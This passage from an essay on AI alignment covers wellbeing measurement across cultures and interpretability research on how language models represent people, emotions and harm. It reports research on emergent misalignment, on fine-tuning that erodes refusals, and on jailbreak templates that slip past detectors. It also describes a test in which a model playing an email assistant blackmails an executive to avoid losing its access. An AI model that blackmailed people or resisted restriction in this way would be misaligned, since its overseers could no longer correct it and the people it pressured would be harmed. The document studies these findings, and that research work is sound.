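For five indicators this is 2.1 / 2.68, or about 78 per cent, and for ten it is 4.2 / 4.78, or about 88 per cent. If everything follows a bell curve, one indicator will put a person on the wrong side of the average about 28 per cent of the time, and ten will about 11 per cent of the time. Two separate groups of ten indicators would therefore come fairly close to meeting the redundancy condition, with L as the latent. They would also meet the mediation condition, but only because the model assumes independent errors.

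That assumption is the least realistic. Someone who likes high numbers will give high answers to all ten questions, and a bad mood will lower all ten. Suppose that half of the 0.42 comes from wellbeing and half from answering habits. The ten questions still fix 88 per cent of the variance in the shared factor, but that factor is now half wellbeing and half answering habits, so they fix only 44 per cent of the variance in wellbeing. No number of such questions would fix more than half of it.

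The formula also assumes that the indicators are equally good, which is unlikely when one comes from the person and nine from acquaintances. The acquaintances may have heard the same stories, in which case their errors will not cancel either.

Reports from other people reduce the effect of one person's answering habits, but what all the reports share may still not be wellbeing. Martin, whose family secretly despise him, would say that his life is going well, and his friends and colleagues would agree. Ten indicators could establish very precisely that he is contented. That would be enough if hedonism is true, but on the other theories something is wrong with his life that none of the indicators would detect. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) defines wellbeing as a match between a person's actual life and their ideal life, and notes that researchers have no gold standard to check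 their measures against. They compare self-reports with other people's reports instead.

The shared factor may not be a single thing. *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index* tested the questions from the Global Flourishing Study on 1,217 Korean adults. Happiness, mental health and meaning grouped closely together, but the index as a whole measured more than one dimension. A learner that looked for the best summary of such answers might find something like good spirits and leave out character and friendship.

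### Whether a score means the same thing everywhere

Researchers test for invariance in stages. *Configural* invariance requires that the questions reflect the same number of underlying factors in every group. *Metric* invariance also requires that a given rise in the factor raises the answers by the same amount in every group. *Scalar* invariance also requires that people at the same level of the factor give the same answers on average in every group. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers would pass the second test but fail the third. Their degrees are the same size, so we can compare temperature rises between them, but we can't compare their raw readings to tell which of two rooms is warmer.

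Swami and colleagues ran these tests on the Satisfaction With Life Scale with 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. A single factor fitted everywhere, and metric invariance more or less held. Scalar invariance held between men and women and between age groups, but it clearly failed across nations. Requiring it across nations lowered an index of model fit by 0.108, while the researchers' guideline allowed a fall of about 0.010.

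To compare countries anyway, the researchers settled for partial invariance, assuming that only two of the five statements worked the same way everywhere. They also left out the samples from Iraq and Nigeria and the Arabic-speaking sample from the United Arab Emirates. This is a common compromise, and a different statistical method gave a very similar ranking. But the ranking depends heavily on those two statements, which themselves passed the strict test in only some of the national groups. Also, most participants were volunteers who answered online.

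In the Netherlands, by contrast, Joshanloo (2022) found full scalar invariance among 5,369 people who all answered in Dutch, including between those of different national backgrounds (*Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*). Swami and colleagues also compared people in the same country who answered in different languages, and found full scalar invariance in none of the six countries, though three came close. Translation may therefore explain some of the failures to reach invariance, but it is hard to be sure because the language groups differed in other ways. The English-speaking Canadians, for example, were on average almost 14 years younger than the French-speaking ones.

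### Rankings that depend on the questions

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) ranks countries by an index with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. It then adds two questions on financial worries, since people disagree about whether money is part of wellbeing or only a means to it. The table gives each country's average score out of 10, with its rank in brackets.

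| Country | Without financial questions | With financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 (1st) | 8.10 (1st) |
| Mexico | 8.19 (2nd) | 7.64 (4th) |
| Brazil | 7.63 (9th) | 7.02 (15th) |
| India | 7.43 (12th) | 6.87 (19th) |
| Hong Kong | 7.17 (16th) | 7.12 (11th) |
| Sweden | 7.04 (18th) | 7.10 (13th) |
| Japan | 5.93 (22nd) | 5.89 (22nd) |

Indonesia and Japan keep their places, but India and Sweden change order. Some of these changes in rank mean little because the scores in the middle are close. With the financial questions included, only 0.13 points separate Argentina in 10th place from Germany in 17th.

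Using a different measure has a larger effect. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* covers 162 countries between 2009 and 2019 and finds a correlation of 0.75 between countries' average scores on the ladder and on an index of flourishing. Yet Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, the top three on the ladder, came 13th, 22nd and 12th on the index. Australia came third of 162 on that index but 16th of 22 on the Global Flourishing Study's index, even with the financial questions included. Both indexes are meant to measure flourishing, but they use different questions and data from different years.

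The Global Flourishing Study team warns against reading too much into such comparisons. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) reports only partial metric and scalar invariance for the index. When the team tried out the questionnaire, people in different countries understood some questions differently. The team therefore analyses each country separately before combining the results. This is a sensible way to study what correlates with flourishing, such as marriage or work, but it does not show that Indonesians are doing better than the Japanese.

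### Cultural objections

Some psychologists think the standard questions measure a Western kind of wellbeing. In 2015 Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida published a scale of *interdependent happiness*, with items such as whether the people around you are happy too and whether you can do what you want without troubling others. On this view, a woman who is content while her family is miserable is not doing well. The Global Flourishing Study measures whether people are satisfied with their relationships, but its index does not cover how their relatives are doing.

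People also have different things in mind when they answer the same question. Swami and colleagues describe interviews in which Germans explained satisfaction with life in terms of basic needs, such as somewhere to live, while Chinese participants mentioned good living conditions, such as a high income. Older men in Britain talked about adjustment and contentment, while those in India talked more about closeness to their children.

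A defender can reply that the scales are meant to work this way, because each person judges their life by their own standards. A British man and an Indian man could then share the concept of a satisfying life while wanting different things from it, just as people share the concept of liberty but disagree about how much it matters. This reply works well for life satisfaction but less well for an index whose components are chosen in advance. It also assumes that a life is good for someone if it meets their standards, which objective-list theorists deny.

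*Aversion to happiness* is harder to deal with. A 2014 review by Mohsen Joshanloo and the philosopher Dan Weijers found this attitude in both Western and non-Western cultures. Some people believe that great happiness invites misfortune, or that it makes a person selfish or shallow. Someone who believes this may feel less happy, may be as happy as anyone else but reluctant to admit it, or may not want to be happier. An AI that tried to raise that person's happiness score would be giving them something they had good reason to refuse, given their beliefs.

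Cultures also differ in *response style*, meaning how people use a rating scale whatever the question is about. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of rating scales more often than North Americans did. Japan's average of 5.9 is close to the middle of a scale from 0 to 10, so its last place may partly reflect this habit. Tests of invariance might not detect the habit, because they identify questions that work differently from the others, and a habit that lowers every answer equally has the same effect on scores as lower wellbeing.

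One remedy is to have people in each country rate the same imaginary lives as well as their own. If Danes give a described person a higher score than Italians do, researchers can adjust for the difference. Viola Angelini and her colleagues did this in several European countries and reported in 2014 that differences in how people used the scale explained a large part of the gaps in ratings between countries. The method assumes that everyone pictures the described life the same way, but the interviews with German and Chinese participants give some reason to doubt that.

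### Whether anyone can average happiness

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raise a problem that would remain even if everyone used the scale the same way. Happiness surveys rank the possible answers but do not measure the distances between them. Suppose everyone in one town says they are "pretty happy", while in a second town 60 per cent say "very happy" and 40 per cent say "not too happy". If "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" count as 3, 2 and 1, the second town is happier on average, by 2.2 to 2. But if "not too happy" is twice as far below "pretty happy" as "very happy" is above it, the scores should be 3, 2 and 0. The second town's average then falls to 1.8, which makes the first town happier.

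If the second town had had no unhappy people, it would have ranked at least as high as the first under any numbers that kept the answers in order. But Bond and Lang (2019) point out in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. This makes the conditions for ranking two groups with certainty so strict that real data will probably never meet them. Standard statistical models avoid this problem by assuming that happiness has a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. Even then, the ranking is certain only if happiness varies exactly as much in one group as in the other. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

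The simplest reply is to compare medians instead of averages. The median person in the second town is "very happy" whatever numbers we attach to the answers, so this gives a definite ranking. But it ignores how badly off the unhappy 40 per cent are, which should matter to anyone who cares about people's wellbeing. Another reply uses response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times carry some information about how happiness varies among people who give the same answer.

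In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) examined how often uneven spacing between the answers on a wellbeing scale matters in practice. They ran experiments on how people use response scales and found that most treat the steps as equal or nearly so. They also reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates, and calculated how uneven the spacing would have to be to reverse the direction of each estimated effect. About 60 per cent of the estimates could reverse if any spacing was allowed, but only about 25 per cent could if the spacing was limited to what the experiments suggested was plausible. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to reverse.

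This is a good answer to the claim that happiness data show nothing, though a quarter is still a lot. It deals mainly with the spacing between answers, and Kaiser and Lepinteur treat whether a 6 means the same to different people as a separate question. Bond and Lang tested the assumption that different groups translate their happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently rejected it.

The relative sizes of effects are also much less certain than their direction. The data show fairly reliably that unemployment is bad for people and income is good for them, but plausible changes in spacing greatly alter estimates of how much income would make up for losing a job. An AI that learned about wellbeing from such data could be right about what helps and harms people but still make bad trade-offs between the two.

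## How language models represent people, welfare and harm

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model and change any part of the model to see the effect, whereas research on human wellbeing depends heavily on what people say. This access has let researchers test whether models represent people, emotions and harm, and whether those representations affect what the models write.

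Suppose a user asks a model how to poison a neighbour, and the model refuses. The model may have a concept of harm, meaning that something inside it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. That concept may also have caused the refusal, although the word "poison" alone might have triggered it. The model may care about the neighbour, or only about giving the sort of answer its raters liked. There is good evidence that models have such concepts and some evidence that they act on them, but very little that they care about the people involved.

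### Reading a network and changing it

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that carries information about something and may affect what the model does.

Researchers can look for such a pattern with a *linear probe*. They run labelled examples through the model, record the activations, and find a weight for each number in them so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, as it processed true and false statements. The probe separated true from false best in the middle layers. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) explains that researchers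 usually take a reasonably accurate probe to suggest that the model encodes the property.

But a probe can be accurate without detecting what it was trained to detect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, even if the speaker was hiding it. It identified about 76 per cent of hidden emotions correctly, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

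Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection. Researchers label the patterns only after training, by looking at the text that activates each one and guessing what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models.

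Neither method shows that the model uses what it encodes. A network could carry information about a speaker's age as a by-product of processing their grammar, and never use it to decide what to write. To find out, researchers have to intervene. In *steering*, they add a pattern v to the activations h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and v is often the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. When Anthropic greatly amplified the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the pattern clearly affected its output. Steering can also mislead, because a strong push may disrupt the network or change its answer through a mechanism unrelated to the concept. In the most convincing experiments, researchers predict a particular change that other explanations do not predict.

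### People and a peanut in love

A model trained only on text gets no visual evidence of things moving by themselves, but it still has to predict text in which engineers inspect bridges and storms flood them. Linguists use the term *animacy* for the distinction between things that live, feel or act and everything else. Dogs and people are animate, and peanuts normally are not.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested language models on stories that break this rule. The stories came from earlier experiments on people and included one about a smiling peanut that wins two million dollars and one about an oar that cries after a boating accident. People's brains reacted strongly to the oar's first mention, but by the third they reacted no more than to a sailor in the same role. The oar also became much less surprising to ten models from the GPT-2, OPT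 and LLaMA families after its first mention, though only the largest fully matched people by the third.

A model could do this by learning to expect a word it had just seen. Hanna and colleagues therefore wrote 10,000 short sentences with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". In every model, the clue moved the predicted next word closer to what the model would predict for a person. For a kilt that had commented on something, "walk" and "laugh" were likely predictions. But the clue was not always enough. For a telephone that had sighed, the prediction was still "ring".

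These experiments measured only the models' predictions. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for causes in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. They ran the second opening but replaced the signals on some of the network's internal connections with those from the first. If m is the model's average preference for about 450 person words over a similar number of thing words, the connections' share of the effect is:

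(m after replacement − m for second opening) / (m for first opening − m for second opening)

In Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, 1.74 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the effect. GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed about 7 to 13 per cent. Random sets of connections of the same size reproduced almost none of it, so the models use the distinction between animate and inanimate when they choose a word. The experiment covered only the sentence pairs that each model already handled correctly, slightly under half of the total. The connections transferred only partly to other animacy tasks, which suggests that the models have no single mechanism for animacy.

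The concept in these experiments is closer to "agent" than to "human", and the same seems to be true of young infants' concept. It covers whatever a text treats as speaking, wanting or acting. An AI whose care followed this concept might care about a talking peanut, and perhaps care more readily about a chatty computer program than about a person in a coma.

The models' broad groupings of objects resemble people's, but the match seems worse for the properties that matter most here. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares models with patterns of brain activity shared across people, and finds the largest differences in animacy, emotion and social meaning. The paper suggests that human concepts of emotion depend on bodies and relationships as well as words. That is plausible, but a difference from human brain activity does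 not show that a model will apply a concept to the wrong things.

### Emotions and beliefs

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions by having it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a pattern, or vector, for each one. The vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions were, and this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions. The next most important dimension, intensity, correlated at 0.66. The researchers did not find this surprising, because much simpler methods of analysing text might well produce similar results.

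A better test kept the wording almost constant. A user says he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol and his pain has gone, and he asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers. The user expressed no fear, so the model was representing his danger rather than his mood. This is more useful for inherited care than recognising sad words, because people can be badly off without feeling it.

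The model also represents whose emotion it is, using one set of patterns for the speaker and a nearly unrelated set for the other participant in the conversation. These sets work the same way whether the conversation is between a human and an AI or between two invented characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found no pattern that stayed active to record how a particular individual felt. When the text mentions someone again, the model seems to retrieve their emotion from earlier in the text.

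Language models can represent what someone believes separately from what is true, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these representations can help cause the models' answers to questions about other minds. But the survey describes the connection between these representations and planning as brittle, because models often need an explicit prompt to use them. A model might therefore answer correctly that a user does not know a bottle contains poison, but fail to warn the user while working on another task.

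### Separating harm from refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A probe that seems to detect harm might therefore detect only that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using two Llama models and one Qwen model.

The researchers recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply, after the fixed formatting that chat programs add. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to wrongly refuse or comply. Just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers took a steering direction from each point. In Llama 3, both directions could make the model refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94 per cent for the harmfulness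 direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues told the directions apart by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". If one direction represented harm and the other only produced refusals, the first should push the model towards "Certainly" and the second towards "No", and they did. This is good evidence that the models have a concept of harmful requests and that this concept can influence what they do.

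The researchers then trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. This suggests that they still had the concept but no longer acted on it.

The models' concept of harmfulness can also fail, since some persuasive rewordings of harmful requests made the models represent them as harmless. A detector based on the models' own harmfulness measure still caught 75 per cent of the persuasive requests that had worked on the Qwen model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests, caught 17.8 per cent. But when attackers hid the request inside an elaborate template, the detector caught only 53.5 per cent, while Llama Guard caught 91.4 per cent.

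Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, so these models may represent harm as a family of related concepts. They mention an earlier study that used a sparse autoencoder and found patterns for harm that often responded to particular dangerous words. All this work concerns requests that a chatbot should refuse. A model could recognise such requests very well without representing what is bad for someone who is lonely, or whose family secretly despise him.

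### Predicting how satisfied people are

Tests of how well models understand welfare have mostly examined their answers rather than their internal representations. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries, on a scale from 0 to 10, from descriptions that included each person's income, health, marital status and sense of freedom.

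GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B were wrong by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate model, by 1.80. An ordinary statistical regression was wrong by 1.37. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because it was fitted to 80 per cent of the survey data, while the models had no special training for the task. The models did roughly capture what goes with a satisfying life, such as good health and a higher income.

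All four models gave too little weight to freedom and income, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three greatly overestimated how much education matters when income and other circumstances are the same, perhaps because people write so much about its value. The models' errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. The regression had the same problem, but less severely, because predictions near the average miss people at the extremes. A system that relied on the models' predictions would be least accurate about the people who most needed help.

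Differences between countries nearly disappeared in the models' predictions. After adjusting for people's circumstances, average life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, even though the models were given each person's country. They missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and much of the low satisfaction of Ethiopians and Zimbabweans. Some of this error may reflect differences in how people use rating scales rather than differences in wellbeing. But the errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which suggests that the models learned what a good life is mostly from people who write online.

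Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa. Its predictions improved for that region but also changed for Latin America, which the researchers had told it nothing about.

In another experiment, the researchers showed the models invented research papers claiming, for example, that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less satisfied. Three of the models extended these claims smoothly to cases in between, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. They conclude that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. But anyone who believed the papers might reasonably expect a dragon to be like a dinosaur, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the models' errors about real people. The four models also date from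 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well predict better.

### The same patterns in different models

Several of these representations appear in models from different companies. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in both Llama and Qwen models, although the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 than in Llama 3. Punzo and colleagues found connections that handled animacy in all four of their models, but the connections carried over only partly from one model to another.

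*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that researchers could steer the emotional tone of text in several models and languages, most easily for basic emotions such as sadness, anger and fear. The effect was about 50 per cent on average in Hindi, where it was weakest, and over 80 per cent for German plays. The paper claims universality only for languages and styles that are reasonably common in a model's training data.

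This agreement could reflect the world's structure or shared human text. The weaker results in Hindi are slight evidence for shared text, because Hindi and German speakers presumably feel anger in much the same way, but the models were probably trained on less text about it in Hindi.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for or been told about. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not occur when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention mattered more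 than the code.

Some people saw this as evidence that models have a single direction running from good to bad. If a model represented careless code, cruelty and deceit as unrelated, training it on one should not have affected the others. Even Yudkowsky said it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that models were tying good things together. Training a model to be good in a few ways might then make it good in the other ways too.

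Later work in 2025 partly supported this. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a direction in one misaligned version of a Qwen model. Removing the same direction from versions trained on other kinds of bad advice also reduced their misconduct. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a pattern, associated with villainous characters, that strongly affected such misconduct. Their result suggests that the model had learned to play a certain kind of person rather than reversed its representation of what is good.

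The shift is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the changes in a model's activations overlapped considerably between the narrow training examples and unrelated questions, as expected if they share a direction. But the model gave much worse answers to some questions than to others. Its activations before the narrow training partly predicted which ones, so what it had already learned also affected which questions it answered badly.

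*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that all good conduct lies along one direction. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the trained model with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised the honesty score to 74.6 or 79.4 per cent, depending on the steering method, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. If honesty and the rest of good conduct shared one direction, restoring honesty should have restored the rest as well.

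The harmful direction in these models is therefore probably broad, but it does not account for all of their morality. Emergent misalignment also shows that a model's conduct can change easily while its knowledge stays much the same, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. This fits the distinction in Alfour and davidad's dialogue between understanding what is good and reliably acting on it. In the opening case, the model's slight preference for people did not survive many rounds of further training, but its concept of them might have.

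### How models rank human lives

If a model has stable preferences about what happens to people, that comes closer to care than merely representing them does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then:

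P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ converts the difference into a probability using a bell curve. If a set of values predicts the model's choices well, that is evidence that the choices are consistent.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options produced a cycle, where the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. In more than 60 per cent of their answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest.

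To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring any country's people.

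The ratio of ten to one depends heavily on the curve. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A rate of ten requires a Δb of about 2.3a, which is also how much the value the model assigns rises between one life and ten, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Halving Δb would reduce the rate to about three. If a model's preferences depended little on the number of lives, a would be small, so even a slight preference between countries could look like an enormous difference in the value it placed on a life.

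The questions themselves raise further doubts. The model had to answer "A" or "B", so it could not say that lives in two countries were equally valuable. If it was otherwise indifferent, a slight association with a country's name could decide its answer. The prompt also described the options as observations, and the model had to choose the one whose "implied state of the world" it preferred. A model might reasonably take news about people in one country as evidence of other events there. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that small changes in how researchers present survey questions can greatly change the cultural values models express.

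Mazeika and colleagues averaged over different framings, checked how robust their calculations were, and found too few circular preferences for the answers to be random. Their results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently under this kind of questioning, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person if it had the power to choose. The researchers could also read the rankings from the models' activations with a probe, but this does not show that those activations caused the choices.

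### Recognising distress and caring about it

Sofroniew and colleagues tested for causal effects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between 64 activities and scored each activity with the Elo system used to rank chess players. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

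Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move the model's chance of choosing an activity from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. The emotion vectors therefore affect the model's stated preferences. But the steering did not change what the activities would do for anyone. The model's choices could depend on a general sense that an activity is pleasant, which normally goes along with helping people but might not always. Human choices also depend on feelings, so this result does not show that the model has no concern for people.

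Some of the model's reactions do look like concern. When it was asked to make a game more engaging for young people on low incomes who were spending heavily on games of chance, it listed the ways this could hurt them and then refused. Its "anger" vector was strongly active while it listed these possible harms.

In another test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair just before he is due to restrict its access. The "desperate" vector became highly active as the model processed his plea to keep the affair secret, but the model could recognise his distress and still blackmail him. The vector was active again as the model decided to do so. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail substantially more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common.

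Clearer signs of care would also be easy to misread. When a user says he has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing, activation of the "loving" vector rises just before the model replies, and the model urges him to take the pains seriously. Both a model that cared about the man and one that cared only about sounding caring would answer this way.

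## What happens to a concept when its holder learns more and optimises harder

Suppose the young model in the opening case has our concept of a human and cares slightly about the people it covers. Its successors will learn more, which may leave "human" without a clear meaning in their picture of the world. They will also search through far more possible actions, including some that fit the concept in ways nobody intended. The fourth step of the optimistic argument is that care survives gains in capability, and either change could make that false.

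### Carrying a goal into a new world-model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the first problem an ontological crisis. His example resembles Arbital's diamond-making machine, except that the agent can replace its basic categories. The agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, and then switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms. Its builders could avoid the problem by giving it a goal about its own sensor readings, which exist in any model. De Blanc rejects that solution because people want the place itself to be warm, and a reading is only a proxy for that.

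He proposes translating each state of the new model back into the old one and scoring it there. If U is the old goal and φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, the new goal is:

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U(t)

The agent chooses φ, along with a second translation in the other direction, so that each model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

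De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It then learns that there are five squares. The best translation his program found matched the new ends with the old ends and treated the new middle square as about half the old second square and half the old third, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. Other goals carry over less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

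De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It would also be risky for people, because it considers only how things behave and how they appear to the agent. Suppose the old model had a single state for Ana, and the new one distinguishes Ana from a digital copy that acts as she does. The method would probably map both to the old state for Ana, so a goal of keeping her alive would be met even if only the copy survived. Inherited care lacks even an ad hoc rule like this, so what happens to it depends on how the network happens to generalise.

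### Whales, death and mothers

De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Many such changes are much less painful than losing a religious faith.

For centuries most Europeans classed whales as fish. Linnaeus moved them to the mammals in 1758, but many people didn't accept the change, and in 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, so a merchant owed a fee for its inspection. Nearly everyone now accepts that whales are mammals, but "whale" still refers to the same animals, and people who hunted or admired them could carry on as before.

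"Death" became harder to apply as medical technology improved. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart, breathing and brain all stopped within minutes of one another, so it hardly mattered which of them the word referred to. Mechanical ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead, and American states later wrote this standard into law. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead on this basis. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject the standard on religious grounds, and she remained on a ventilator until 2018.

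In vitro fertilisation similarly made "mother" ambiguous, because doctors could now place an embryo from one woman's egg in another woman's womb. In 1993 the Supreme Court of California had to choose between two such women. It ruled for the genetic mother because she was the one who had intended to raise the child. In Britain, the woman who carries a child is its legal mother, whoever provided the egg.

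In these cases the concept stayed intact as people learned more, but split when they gained new powers. Sometimes new knowledge is enough to split or discredit a concept. Nineteenth-century chemists found that "jade" covers two different minerals, and better explanations of disease and bad weather largely replaced the belief in witches. But the pattern makes sense, because people who learn more are mostly redescribing cases they can already classify, while people with new powers can separate features that had always occurred together. "Human" has been easy to apply so far because our closest relatives are extinct and nobody can copy a brain.

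If a very powerful AI created many such cases at once, sharing our concept would not be enough for it to decide them, just as the concept "mother" was not enough for the judges in California. Judges and doctors could at least argue in public and hear from the families. An AI with only inherited care might decide according to its other preferences.

### Options that ants cannot imagine

People understood what ventilators did, but Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers options that the weaker party cannot understand at all. In his story, humans serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve us, with a different kind of alignment in each version.

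In one version, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm anteaters and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the ant hill is sacred. The humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, but they cannot move any ants into space, even if the ants might have liked that.

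In a thought experiment, the most careful humans set up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a very different creature.

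The comparison may exaggerate the gap between people and an AI, since people can learn about farms, planets and relativity. Conitzer considers whether nothing important is beyond human understanding, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. His story also applies to smaller gaps. Humans who keep strictly to the ants' concepts let the ants die of a fungus, and extending those concepts requires choices that the ants never made.

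### Why the highest score can be wrong

Optimisation can cause trouble even if an AI learns nothing new. Suppose an AI can make any of a million different beings, and scores each from 0 to 100 for how human it is. For 999,990 of them, its score is at most 95 and within two points of the one people would give. The other ten are strange things that people would score at 0 but the AI scores at 99. If researchers check 1,000 of the beings at random, there is about a 99 per cent chance that they will miss all ten. But if the AI makes the being it scores highest, it will make one of those ten.

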